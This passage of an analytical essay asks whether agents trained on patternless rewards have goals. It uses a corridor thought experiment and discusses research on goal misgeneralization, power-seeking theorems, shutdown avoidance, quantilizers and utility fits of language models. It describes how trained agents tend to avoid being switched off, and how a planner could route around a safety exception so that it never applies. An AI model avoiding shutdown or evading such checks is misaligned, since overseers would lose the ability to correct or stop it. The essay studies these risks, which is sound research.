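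So behaviour can identify an unstructured reward if the planner is known, though the number of observations needed grows with the length of the list. Suppose a biased agent subtracts 10 from the value of every even-numbered cell before it compares its options. It will make the same 784 choices as an unbiased agent for which those cells are worth 10 less. No further layout can distinguish the two, because the bias affects the same cells in every layout. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this ambiguity worse than the familiar kinds, since observing the agent in more environments may not resolve it.

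The comparison of lengths changes when there are many layouts, as with the rings, because the shortest description of the behaviour may then contain the list. In that case the training reward is no longer 793 bits behind, but it still only ties with the degenerate pairs. A planner that "ignores" the reward now contains the 100 numbers and uses them just as it would use a reward. I doubt that the two splits then describe different agents. They draw the line between wanting and planning in different places, and we can't determine from behaviour where it belongs.

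An appendix to the same paper suggests that the agent's algorithm might settle what its goal is. In a poker example, Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, staying in the hand so that the two compare cards. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he does. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

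If we could read her algorithm, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is below one half. Either interpretation is correct only if the variable named "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning. The programmer chooses the variable names in a program, and a brain or a trained network has no named variables.

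### Is there anything objective to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that neither observing an agent's behaviour nor examining its internals can give an objective measurement of goal-directedness. Their most general argument is about granularity. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. For any goal that we can state as a list of conditions, we can add another condition, such as being able to eat the cheese today, and get a slightly different goal. They see no general way to tell which of the two goals the mouse has.

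The corridor agent raises the same difficulty, since it may be seeking cell 70, the highest number, or any number above 250. Experiments can separate these goals. If we move cell 70, an agent that seeks that cell follows it. If a planning agent learns that a new cell has a higher number, it goes there if it seeks the highest number, but may stay if it seeks any number above 250. But the list of candidate goals never ends, because we can always add a condition to one of them, such as "until next Tuesday".

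Rajcic and Søgaard also object to behavioural measures, chiefly maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). In a maze without cheese, nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets any, so MEG is zero for every behaviour. They point out that zero is then also the highest possible score, so a mouse that searches every corner and a mouse that wanders about count as equally directed towards cheese. I think one can rightly answer that MEG applies to a particular set of situations, and that mazes with cheese would separate the two mice, but this means somebody has to choose the mazes.

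Another objection is that MEG models one agent in an otherwise passive world. If two mice compete for the cheese and each tries to anticipate the other, the calculation needs game theory, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for real systems that interact with people and each other, but not for a single agent in a corridor.

They are equally critical of Xu and Rivera's method, which trains a classifier on the internal activations of models that had either sparse or dense training signals. Different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a classifier trained on some of them may fail on others. Part of a goal can also lie outside the agent. A mouse may have learned to look for something yellow, which amounts to looking for cheese only because of its surroundings. Arbitrary rewards raise a further problem,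 because the sparsity of a reward function does not determine whether it has a pattern. Setting each cell's reward equal to the cell's number gives a dense reward function that takes one line to state, while rewarding twelve arbitrary cells among 10,000 gives a sparse one with no pattern.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in networks. That seems too strong, because these networks sorted points into two groups and didn't act in any environment, and it is hard to tell what a network has learned from its raw weights. In a network with hidden units, for example, swapping two of them rearranges the weights without changing what the network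 computes. Running each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned. The test shows that one kind of probe failed, but a better one might succeed.

The best answer to Rajcic and Søgaard's overall position is that a measurement can depend on a frame of reference and still have a right answer within it. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the track, and both figures are correct. Likewise, once we fix the candidate goals, the layouts and the mechanistic alternatives, there is a fact about which candidate best predicts the agent's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this. They are open to treating the measures as useful tools, provided researchers state their assumptions, and they say the measures capture the fit between a model and a system. They propose putting agents into realistic simulations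 and watching what they do, without first deciding which goals the agents have.

### Same moves, different insides

Three different programs would each make the agent walk to cell 70 in the original corridor and stay there. The first stores 100 letters, one for each cell. The second stores the number 70 and compares it with the number of the current cell. The third stores the 100 rewards and plans a route at every step.

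If we remove cell 70 and join its neighbours, the program with the letters and the program that stores only the number 70 both step back and forth between cells 69 and 71 for ever. The planner walks to the cell with the second-highest reward. Behaviour therefore gives evidence about what is inside, as long as we change the corridor.

A large enough table could imitate the planner in every test, but no machine could store it. If a program of a few thousand bits always finds the best remaining cell, it must compute the answer rather than look it up. Behaviour can therefore rule out a table if we also know that the program is too small to store one. This evidence still doesn't show how the program works, or whether it stores the rewards or only a ranking of the cells.

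In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Mark Xu proposes to define goal-directedness by an agent's internal workings. Roughly, an agent is mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. Xu compares this with the distinction between two kinds of simple abstract machine: deterministic machines, which always have exactly one next state, and nondeterministic ones, which may have several. Every nondeterministic machine has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same inputs, though it usually needs exponentially more states. A machine's inputs and outputs therefore don't determine whether it is nondeterministic, which depends on how it works inside.

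The third program easily meets the main condition, because its list and its planner are separate pieces of code. If we lower cell 70's entry in the list so that cell 20 has the highest reward, the program walks to cell 20 from everywhere. In the program with the letters, the same change requires rewriting 51 letters, those for cells 20 to 70. If we replace the third program's whole list, its planner gets new destinations without any change to the planning code.

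Xu adds that the part of the agent that is its goal should be "relatively compact", which is another problem for the random list. If the planning code takes 2,000 bits, the list makes up 29% of the program in a corridor of 100 cells and 98% in a corridor of 10,000. The list can seem bulky compared with the rest of the program, but compact compared with the tables it replaces across thousands of layouts. Looking inside the agent can show whether it contains the list and uses it, but not how short a goal has to be.

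Xu's conditions don't include far-sightedness, because the internal difference between a far-sighted agent and a near-sighted one can be a single number, the discount factor. A myopic program that looks up three rewards and moves to the highest has the same list of rewards and almost the same code as the far-sighted planner. But the description lengths of their policies differ enormously in the corridor, so judging by mechanism and judging by behaviour give different results here.

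It is an open question whether trained networks have this kind of structure. Xu conjectures, under conditions the post leaves vague, that an agent which reliably achieves complicated goals in diverse environments will contain explicit optimisation, but also asks whether a collection of heuristics could do the same. Research on mice gives some reason for doubt. A 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity that tracked how far a mouse had got through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this to mean that the mice didn't need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it.

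In the 2020 essay series *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo argued against treating goals as utility functions over states of the world, and suggested that an agent formulates its goals in whatever concepts it has. These concepts may concern the outside world, rules of conduct or the agent's own thinking. On this account, how long a list we need to describe a goal matters less than which concepts the agent itself uses.

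An agent trained on the random list can be read in two ways. If it has a general concept such as "the value stored for this cell", its goal is to be where that value is highest. That goal is short to state, and the 100 numbers are things the agent knows, like prices a shopper has memorised. If it has no such concept and only a separate pull towards each cell, it has 100 small preferences with nothing uniting them. We could look for the difference by adding a cell and writing a number for it into the agent's memory. An agent with the general concept would take the new number into account at once. The painted floor raised the same issue, except that the numbers were outside the agent.

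### The reward in training and the goal that results

All of this assumes that the agent contains the list, which training doesn't guarantee. Alex Turner argues that reward is not the optimisation target. In many common algorithms, reward adjusts the network so that the computations that led to a high reward are more likely to occur again. An agent can learn this way without representing reward, just as a dog can learn to sit without a concept of training.

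*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a discussion forum, reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern disagrees, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Both views can be right about the corridor, depending on the agent. A planner that consults the list at every step directly optimises the reward, and if we delete the list, it has no basis for choosing a move. A network trained only to output moves behaves exactly as before if we delete the list after training.

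*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a goal as a state that an agent steers towards from a goal as a metric of success used to adjust the agent. If training stops when the agent goes into use, the metric stops operating and only the steering remains. The random numbers were certainly the corridor agent's metric during training, but the state it steers towards afterwards may be just cell 70.

The best-known demonstration that an agent can pursue something other than what it was rewarded for is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with obstacles and enemies in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently,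 but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made them much more likely to go for it.

Other games gave similar results. One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Another agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. It needed keys to open the chests and received a reward only for opening chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

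Langosco and colleagues use the comparison between agents and devices to say that a policy misgeneralises its goal if it gets little reward in a new environment while its behaviour there still looks more like an agent's than a device's. They name two preconditions. First, training must be varied enough for the network to learn skills that carry over, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves. Second, some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but not later.

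Random rewards can have a simpler proxy, even though nothing simpler correlates with the numbers themselves. For a far-sighted agent in one fixed corridor, the goal "reach cell 70" leads to exactly the same moves as the full list of rewards, and it is far easier to learn. The two lead to different moves once someone removes that cell. The corridor also does not meet the first precondition because its layout never varies, so a network trained there may well memorise its moves.

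### What can a network learn from a list with no pattern?

A network with thousands of weights can easily store 100 rewards, but training may not lead it to do so. In the fixed corridor, a far-sighted network that receives the cell's number as input only has to compare it with 70, so it doesn't need to store the fact that cell 43 is worth 88. An agent trained on 800 bits of random rewards could therefore end up with a goal as short as the exit-seeker's.

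The numbers may nevertheless survive in another part of the system. Many algorithms train two networks side by side, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that predicts the return from each state. If $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction for cell $s$ and the agent moves from there to cell $s'$, a perfect critic satisfies

$$V(s) = r(s') + \gamma V(s'), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(s') = V(s) - \gamma V(s')$$

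An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 walks from cell 42 through cell 43 to cell 44 and stays there. The critic's values for cells 42 and 43 are 2,248 and 2,400. Subtracting the discounted value of cell 43 from the value of cell 42 gives $2{,}248 - 0.9 \times 2{,}400 = 88$, which is the reward in cell 43. For the agent that settles in cell 70, we could recover every reward this way except those of cells 1 and 100, which it never enters.

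But the actor can act without the critic, and engineers often discard the critic after training. Someone who found 98 of the 100 numbers in the critic would have found a record of the training reward, which isn't necessarily the agent's goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies. So finding a reward inside a system isn't enough to show that it is the agent's goal. We also need to change the reward we found and see whether the agent acts differently.

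Experiments with random rewards usually avoid complete randomness. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) aimed to train an agent that could take on new tasks without further training. Their encoder compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a short code. A decoder predicts the rewards of other states from that code, and the agent learns to act on the code alone. The training rewards were drawn at random from three kinds: rewards for reaching a single state, random linear functions of the state, and the outputs of small random neural networks.

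All three have structure by design. Frans and colleagues note that completely random functions lead to incompressible representations. In the corridor, for example, an encoder that sees 32 of the 100 rewards learns nothing about the other 68, so the decoder's best guess for each of them is 127.5, with a typical error of about 74.

At test time, 32 samples were enough to specify a task. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent scored between 49 and 67 out of 100 on reaching places, moving in a given direction and following set paths. Its lowest score, 21.3, was for rewards from a procedural noise generator. A rival method that could try ten learned skills in the maze and keep the best scored 27.3 on that task, although the spreads overlap. The agent's low score is only weak evidence that less regular rewards are harder to infer from samples, because scores may not be comparable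 across tasks and this kind of noise varies smoothly from place to place.

A far-sighted agent can also earn nearly all the available reward without generalising. In the corridor, an agent that knows only 32 of the 100 rewards can walk to the best of those, where it receives about 248 per step on average, compared with about 253 for the best cell overall. But it ends up in the best cell overall only 32% of the time, so high reward is poor evidence that an agent has learned the whole list. A myopic agent has more trouble because it needs the rewards of its own cell and both neighbours, and the 32 known rewards include all three for only about 3% of the inner cells.

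Random rewards can even improve training on another task. In *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal studied a popular method that gives an agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. They replaced this bonus with a random one. An untrained network $\Phi$ assigned a value to each state, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ added $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the game's own reward. The researchers re-randomised part of the network at regular intervals. They tested this on 13 Atari games where the novelty bonus had clearly helped, with five runs per game. On a scale where 0 is training without a bonus and 1 is training with the novelty bonus, the random version scored 0.73. When they kept $\Phi$ fixed, it scored 0.37.

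This doesn't test an agent with one arbitrary reward as its only task, because the game's reward was always present. But the formula has a striking consequence for the corridor. If $\Phi$ stays fixed, the extra rewards cancel along any endless path:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Let $\Phi$ be the corridor's random numbers, with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent in cell 42 that walks to cell 44 and stays there receives −123.8, then 128, then −24 at every step after that, for a return of −203. If it stays in cell 42, it receives −20.3 at every step, and its return is also −203, as it is under every other policy. This reward function is as long to write down as the original list, and it gives nearly every move a different number, but an agent trained on it alone has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

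## What does the answer change for prediction and safety?

An observer can describe everything the corridor agent does and still refuse to say that it has a goal. Campolo would have her refuse if the agent's rewards are random. What she loses by refusing depends on what she has to predict. (All corridor figures in this section are own calculations.)

### What does the observer lose?

Someone who only wants to know where the agent will end up in a fixed corridor loses nothing by treating "it settles in cell 70" as a regularity, like the level at which water settles in a tank. She can write this down in 6.6 bits.

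The agent's behaviour is harder to predict when its path is blocked. Suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.995 and stands in cell 50, where the reward is 240. Cell 70 gives 255, and every cell on the way gives 128. The agent walks to cell 70, because 15 extra points per step from then on outweigh 19 steps at 128. But suppose that, before it sets out, someone builds a wall between cells 60 and 61 and opens a side passage that adds ten steps, also at 128 each. An agent that knows about the wall stays in cell 50, because the longer trip is worthwhile only at a discount factor above about 0.9957. From the rule "step right in every cell below 70", we would wrongly predict that the agent pushes against the wall for ever. If we said that it wants to be in cell 70, we would wrongly predict that it uses the side passage.

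Only an observer who knows the rewards can predict the agent's route correctly. To do so, she must work out which route collects the most reward, which means using the rewards as a goal even if she doesn't call them one.

Calling the random list a goal doesn't help predict what the agent will do in cells that nobody has seen yet, because the list has no numbers for them. "It seeks the exit" still applies in those cells, so Campolo's demand for a short description matters for predicting behavior there.

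An observer who doesn't know an agent's rewards can still predict some of its behavior. Suppose the agent comes to a fork. On the left is a single closed cell that it can never leave, and on the right is a wing of 100 cells, in any of which it can settle. All 101 rewards come from the same random source, and the agent knows them. A far-sighted agent turns left only if the highest reward is there, so the odds are 100 to 1 that it turns right. If entering the closed cell means being switched off, the observer has predicted that the agent will avoid being switched off, without attributing any goal to it.

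### Keeping options open

The fork suggests that an agent without a goal can still be dangerous, although the argument about AI risk that started this debate assumes that dangerous systems have goals. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result of the same kind.

They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

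Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the return from state $s$ of the best policy for reward function $R$, and the average is over random draws of $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent collects the reward of its current state whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Their main example is a small graph. From the start, the agent can shut itself down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has two places. In the left room the agent can stay in one of them, but it can only visit the other and come back. In the right room it can stay in either. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the formula gives these values at a discount factor of 0.9:

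| Where the agent is | What it can do from there | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Left room, in the place where it can stay | Stay, or alternate between two places | 0.59 |
| Right room | Stay in either of two places | 0.67 |

The 0.50 is the average of one random draw, and the 0.67 is the average of the higher of two.

A state's power depends on the distribution we draw rewards from. If the reward is always 1 for being shut down and 0 elsewhere, shutdown has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with rearrangements that assign the same numbers to different states.

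If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the rewards on the left with those of matching places on the right makes going right strictly better, because the agent can now do on the right everything it could do on the left before, for the same rewards. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that makes left better has its own partner that makes right better. Some reward functions that make right better have no such partner, because the right room has a second place to stay.

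For any reward function and any discount factor, at least as many of the function's rearrangements make right better than left as make left better than right. For discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, this is false if left and right are swapped. If the agent is very far-sighted and the rewards are uniformly random, going right is best in about 47% of draws, going left in 29% and shutting down in 24%, so the result doesn't imply that the agent will probably go right.

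Turner and colleagues study agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. They prove that, for any one state where such an agent could stay forever, most rearrangements of its reward function lead it to settle elsewhere. These agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown, because after shutdown they can't reach any other such state. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it better to stay alive than to walk into a ghost, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

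Whether the reward has a pattern doesn't affect how often the agent avoids the closed cell at the fork. A reward of 1 for a single exit can be rearranged in 101 ways, one of which puts the exit in the closed cell. If the reward is a list of 101 different random numbers, one in 101 rearrangements puts the highest number there. How far ahead the agent looks does matter, because a myopic agent compares the closed cell only with the first cell of the wing and so chooses the closed cell half the time. A goal that can be stated briefly doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid the closed cell, since an agent whose goal is to be switched off goes straight there.

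### Does counting rewards predict a real agent?

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. An agent with those two values swapped would rob her, but Thorstad doesn't think luck alone prevented the swap. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so not all rearrangements are equally likely in practice.

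The objection is much weaker against an unstructured reward. If someone drew the corridor's numbers at random, every rearrangement was as likely as the list they drew.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that entering it is best under most rearrangements. Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy fix. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states are much alike and value them similarly, but then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

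The right reply depends on the agent. If we replace the closed cell at the fork with 1,000 closed cells, the far-sighted agent with random rewards turns left with a probability of about 91%, because each cell has its own reward and more cells make a high one more likely. The number of cells would matter much less to an agent that values places by a few general features. I think the counting argument therefore fits an agent without a compact goal better than an agent with one.

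Neither reply shows that an agent that avoids shutdown will harm people. As Thorstad points out, an agent may keep its options open because it wants to save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Their theorem also covers only optimal policies, in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it to a range of other ways of choosing, including random choice. The extension requires only that the choice be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changes such as swapping rewards can redirect it. The fork shows why optimality isn't essential. An agent that picked one of the 101 resting cells at random would also avoid the closed one 100 times in 101.

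#### Goals that fit the training

The goal a network learns may differ from the reward it was trained on. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. In the CoinRun game, this set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". Krakovna and Kramar assume the agent learns one reward function from this set at random, then place it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there occurred in training.

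Suppose one of these goals makes shutting down optimal. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If rewards are never negative and the discount factor is high enough, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any of those other states. Swapping its reward with that of one of them makes carrying on better than shutting down. The swap affects no state that the agent met in training, so the new goal fits the training just as well. With $n$ states available for such swaps, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ counterparts that don't. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 99% if $n$ is 100.

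The assumption that rewards are never negative matters. The exit-seeker receives −0.01 in every cell except the exit. In a wing with no exit, carrying on gives it a total discounted reward of −0.1 at a discount factor of 0.9. If shutting down instead gives it −0.01 once and nothing afterward, it shuts down because that total is higher.

The random choice of goal is harder to defend, because it treats whatever the agent has learned as an unstructured reward everywhere outside training. Alex Turner objected to it using the example of a network that steered a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right. Most reward functions that fit this training and are otherwise arbitrary would send the mouse neither to the cheese nor to the top right in a new maze. But when the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the top right and sometimes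 to the cheese.

Krakovna replied that the set of goals is meant to predict only that a network will tend to avoid shutdown, not where it will go in general. Turner accepted that this follows from the assumptions but doubted that the assumptions hold. The maze results somewhat support this doubt, since the network's behaviour in new mazes was far more patterned than a random draw would produce.

#### Random desires

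Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts with random values but reaches a much less alarming conclusion. Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent, assigns a number to each way the world could turn out. These numbers are drawn independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

If Sia has three or more acts to choose from and her values follow the same bell curve for every outcome, she is slightly more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, so it tends to lie near the middle and is less often the highest. In one of Gallow's examples, the three acts have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. In many simple decisions, Sia is also more likely to keep her current desires than to change them.

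Sia's third bias is towards choices that leave her more choices later, a result that agrees with that of Turner and colleagues. Suppose she can take today's prize and end the game, or wait and choose another prize tomorrow. If there are 100 prizes in all and nothing else matters to her, today's prize is the best in only one draw out of 100, so she nearly always waits.

But keeping more choices open can mean risking death. Gallow imagines that Sia can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and that she faces the same decision again each time she survives. If the game allows nine rounds, she has ten plans, from stopping at once to playing all nine. Nine of the ten begin with pulling the trigger, so if Sia is equally likely to choose any plan and sticks to it, there is a 90% chance that she plays. The third bias can also conflict with the first, because a path with many later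 choices is often less predictable. In reply to a commenter, Gallow admitted to having no idea which would be stronger in a particular case.

Gallow's result about pairs of acts is compatible with the prediction at the fork. The corridor agent is as likely to prefer the closed cell to cell 12 as the reverse, but it prefers the closed cell to every other cell in only one of 101 draws on average.

Predictions from power alone therefore depend on the options available. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks an agent's options, and that predicting an agent will pursue power is more useful when it could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. At the fork, we can rank the wing above the closed cell, but once the agent is inside the wing, we can't use power to predict which cell it will choose.

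### Are short goals more dangerous?

Campolo links goals with risk for a different reason. If training expands a short goal into a complete policy, a small error in the goal can affect everything the agent does.

The corridor is an example of this. The exit-seeker's target, cell 70, is 1000110 in binary. If the first digit flips, the agent heads for cell 6 instead and makes a different move in 65 cells. One wrong entry in a lookup table changes only one move, but that can still do a lot of harm. If the entry for cell 40 changes from "right" to "stay", an agent that starts in cells 1 to 40 never reaches the exit.

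The random list is much less fragile. Suppose the highest reward is 255, in cell 70, and the next highest is 250. Ignoring ties, a single flipped bit could change a far-sighted agent's destination only if it were one of five among the list's 800, and the agent would then go to the cell with 250. One wrong number affects a myopic agent's moves in at most three cells.

But people who worry about misspecified goals are thinking of systems that follow a flawed instruction exactly, not of flipped bits. Thorstad quotes an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. That instruction is short, but a random list is no safer against this kind of failure, because it contains no information about what people want.

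Thorstad doubts that language models would treat such an instruction as their whole goal. When asked whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research, OpenAI's GPT-4o said it would not and gave moral reasons. This suggests that the model's training, and not only the instruction, shaped its answer. However, this is a single answer to a hypothetical question, given by a model that Thorstad calls far from the best, and it doesn't show what a more capable system would do when it could act.

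#### Pursuing a goal less hard

Campolo also suggests that an agent can keep its goal and become safer by pursuing it less hard, as the quantilizer described earlier does. A quantilizer starts with the options that some ordinary way of choosing would produce, such as imitating a person, ranks them, and samples only from the highest-scoring share $q$. This makes no act more than $1/q$ times as likely as it ordinarily is. With $q$ at 10%, an act that ordinarily happens once in a million choices happens at most once in 100,000.

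That limit holds for any score, with or without a pattern, but how much reward the extra caution loses varies. Suppose the ordinary choice is to settle in one of the 100 cells at random. With random rewards, picking at random from the best ten cells earns an average of about 242 per step, compared with about 253 for the best cell. The exit-seeker loses far more, because it reaches the exit only one time in ten and the other 99 cells tie for second place.

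Whether a quantilizer accepts shutdown also depends on the ordinary choice. If each of the 101 cells at the fork is equally likely under that choice, a quantilizer enters the closed cell with probability 1/101, the same as a full optimiser. If the ordinary choice is the closed cell half the time, a quantilizer with random rewards enters it about 10% of the time. Pursuing the goal less strongly therefore helps only if the ordinary behaviour is already fairly safe.

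#### A goal with exceptions

Campolo also proposes combining a short goal with a list of fixed responses for unusual situations. In the corridor, this could be "go to cell 70, but stop in cell 30 if the red light is on". Specifying exceptional moves in ten cells would add about 54 bits to the 6.6 for the goal. The total of about 61 bits is still far less than the 157 needed to specify an arbitrary policy.

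The list of exceptions protects people only in the situations someone thought to include. A planner may also learn to avoid the exceptions. If the corridor is a ring and a stop in cell 30 would keep the agent from its reward, a far-sighted agent that knows about the light has a reason to go round the other way, so that the exception never applies. The design works better if the agent plans as though the exceptions didn't exist, but then it can't plan around a stop even when people would want it to.

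### Do language models' choices fit a utility function?

Researchers have begun to look for something like a goal in language models' stated preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a single consistent utility function can represent these preferences across many scenarios. It reports that more capable models appear to have more coherent values, and takes this as a reason to study and shape those values before the systems become more powerful.

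A good fit would be very unlikely if the choices were arbitrary. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs, so recording an arbitrary choice from each pair takes 4,950 bits. If the choices follow a single ranking, about 525 bits are enough, even if the ranking itself has no pattern. Consistency therefore makes the description more than nine times shorter.

But an agent that ranked outcomes by the corridor's random numbers would pass this test perfectly, and so would a model that had copied one consistent person's opinions. A good fit shows that the answers are consistent with each other, but not that a short rule produces them or that the model would act on them.

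To find out whether the utility function is compact, researchers would have to fit a short rule to some of the outcomes and test whether it predicts choices among others they had held back. A rule such as "the more lives saved, the better" could pass this test, but no rule could if the utilities were random numbers, because knowing 99 of them doesn't help predict the hundredth.

A poor fit would be harder to interpret. The model might have no stable preferences, or its answers might depend on the wording of the question or the order of the options. Or it might care about something the listed outcomes leave out. For example, the patrolling sentry from earlier has a simple task that no reward on cells can capture, so an observer who only asked which cell it preferred could easily conclude that it had no goal.
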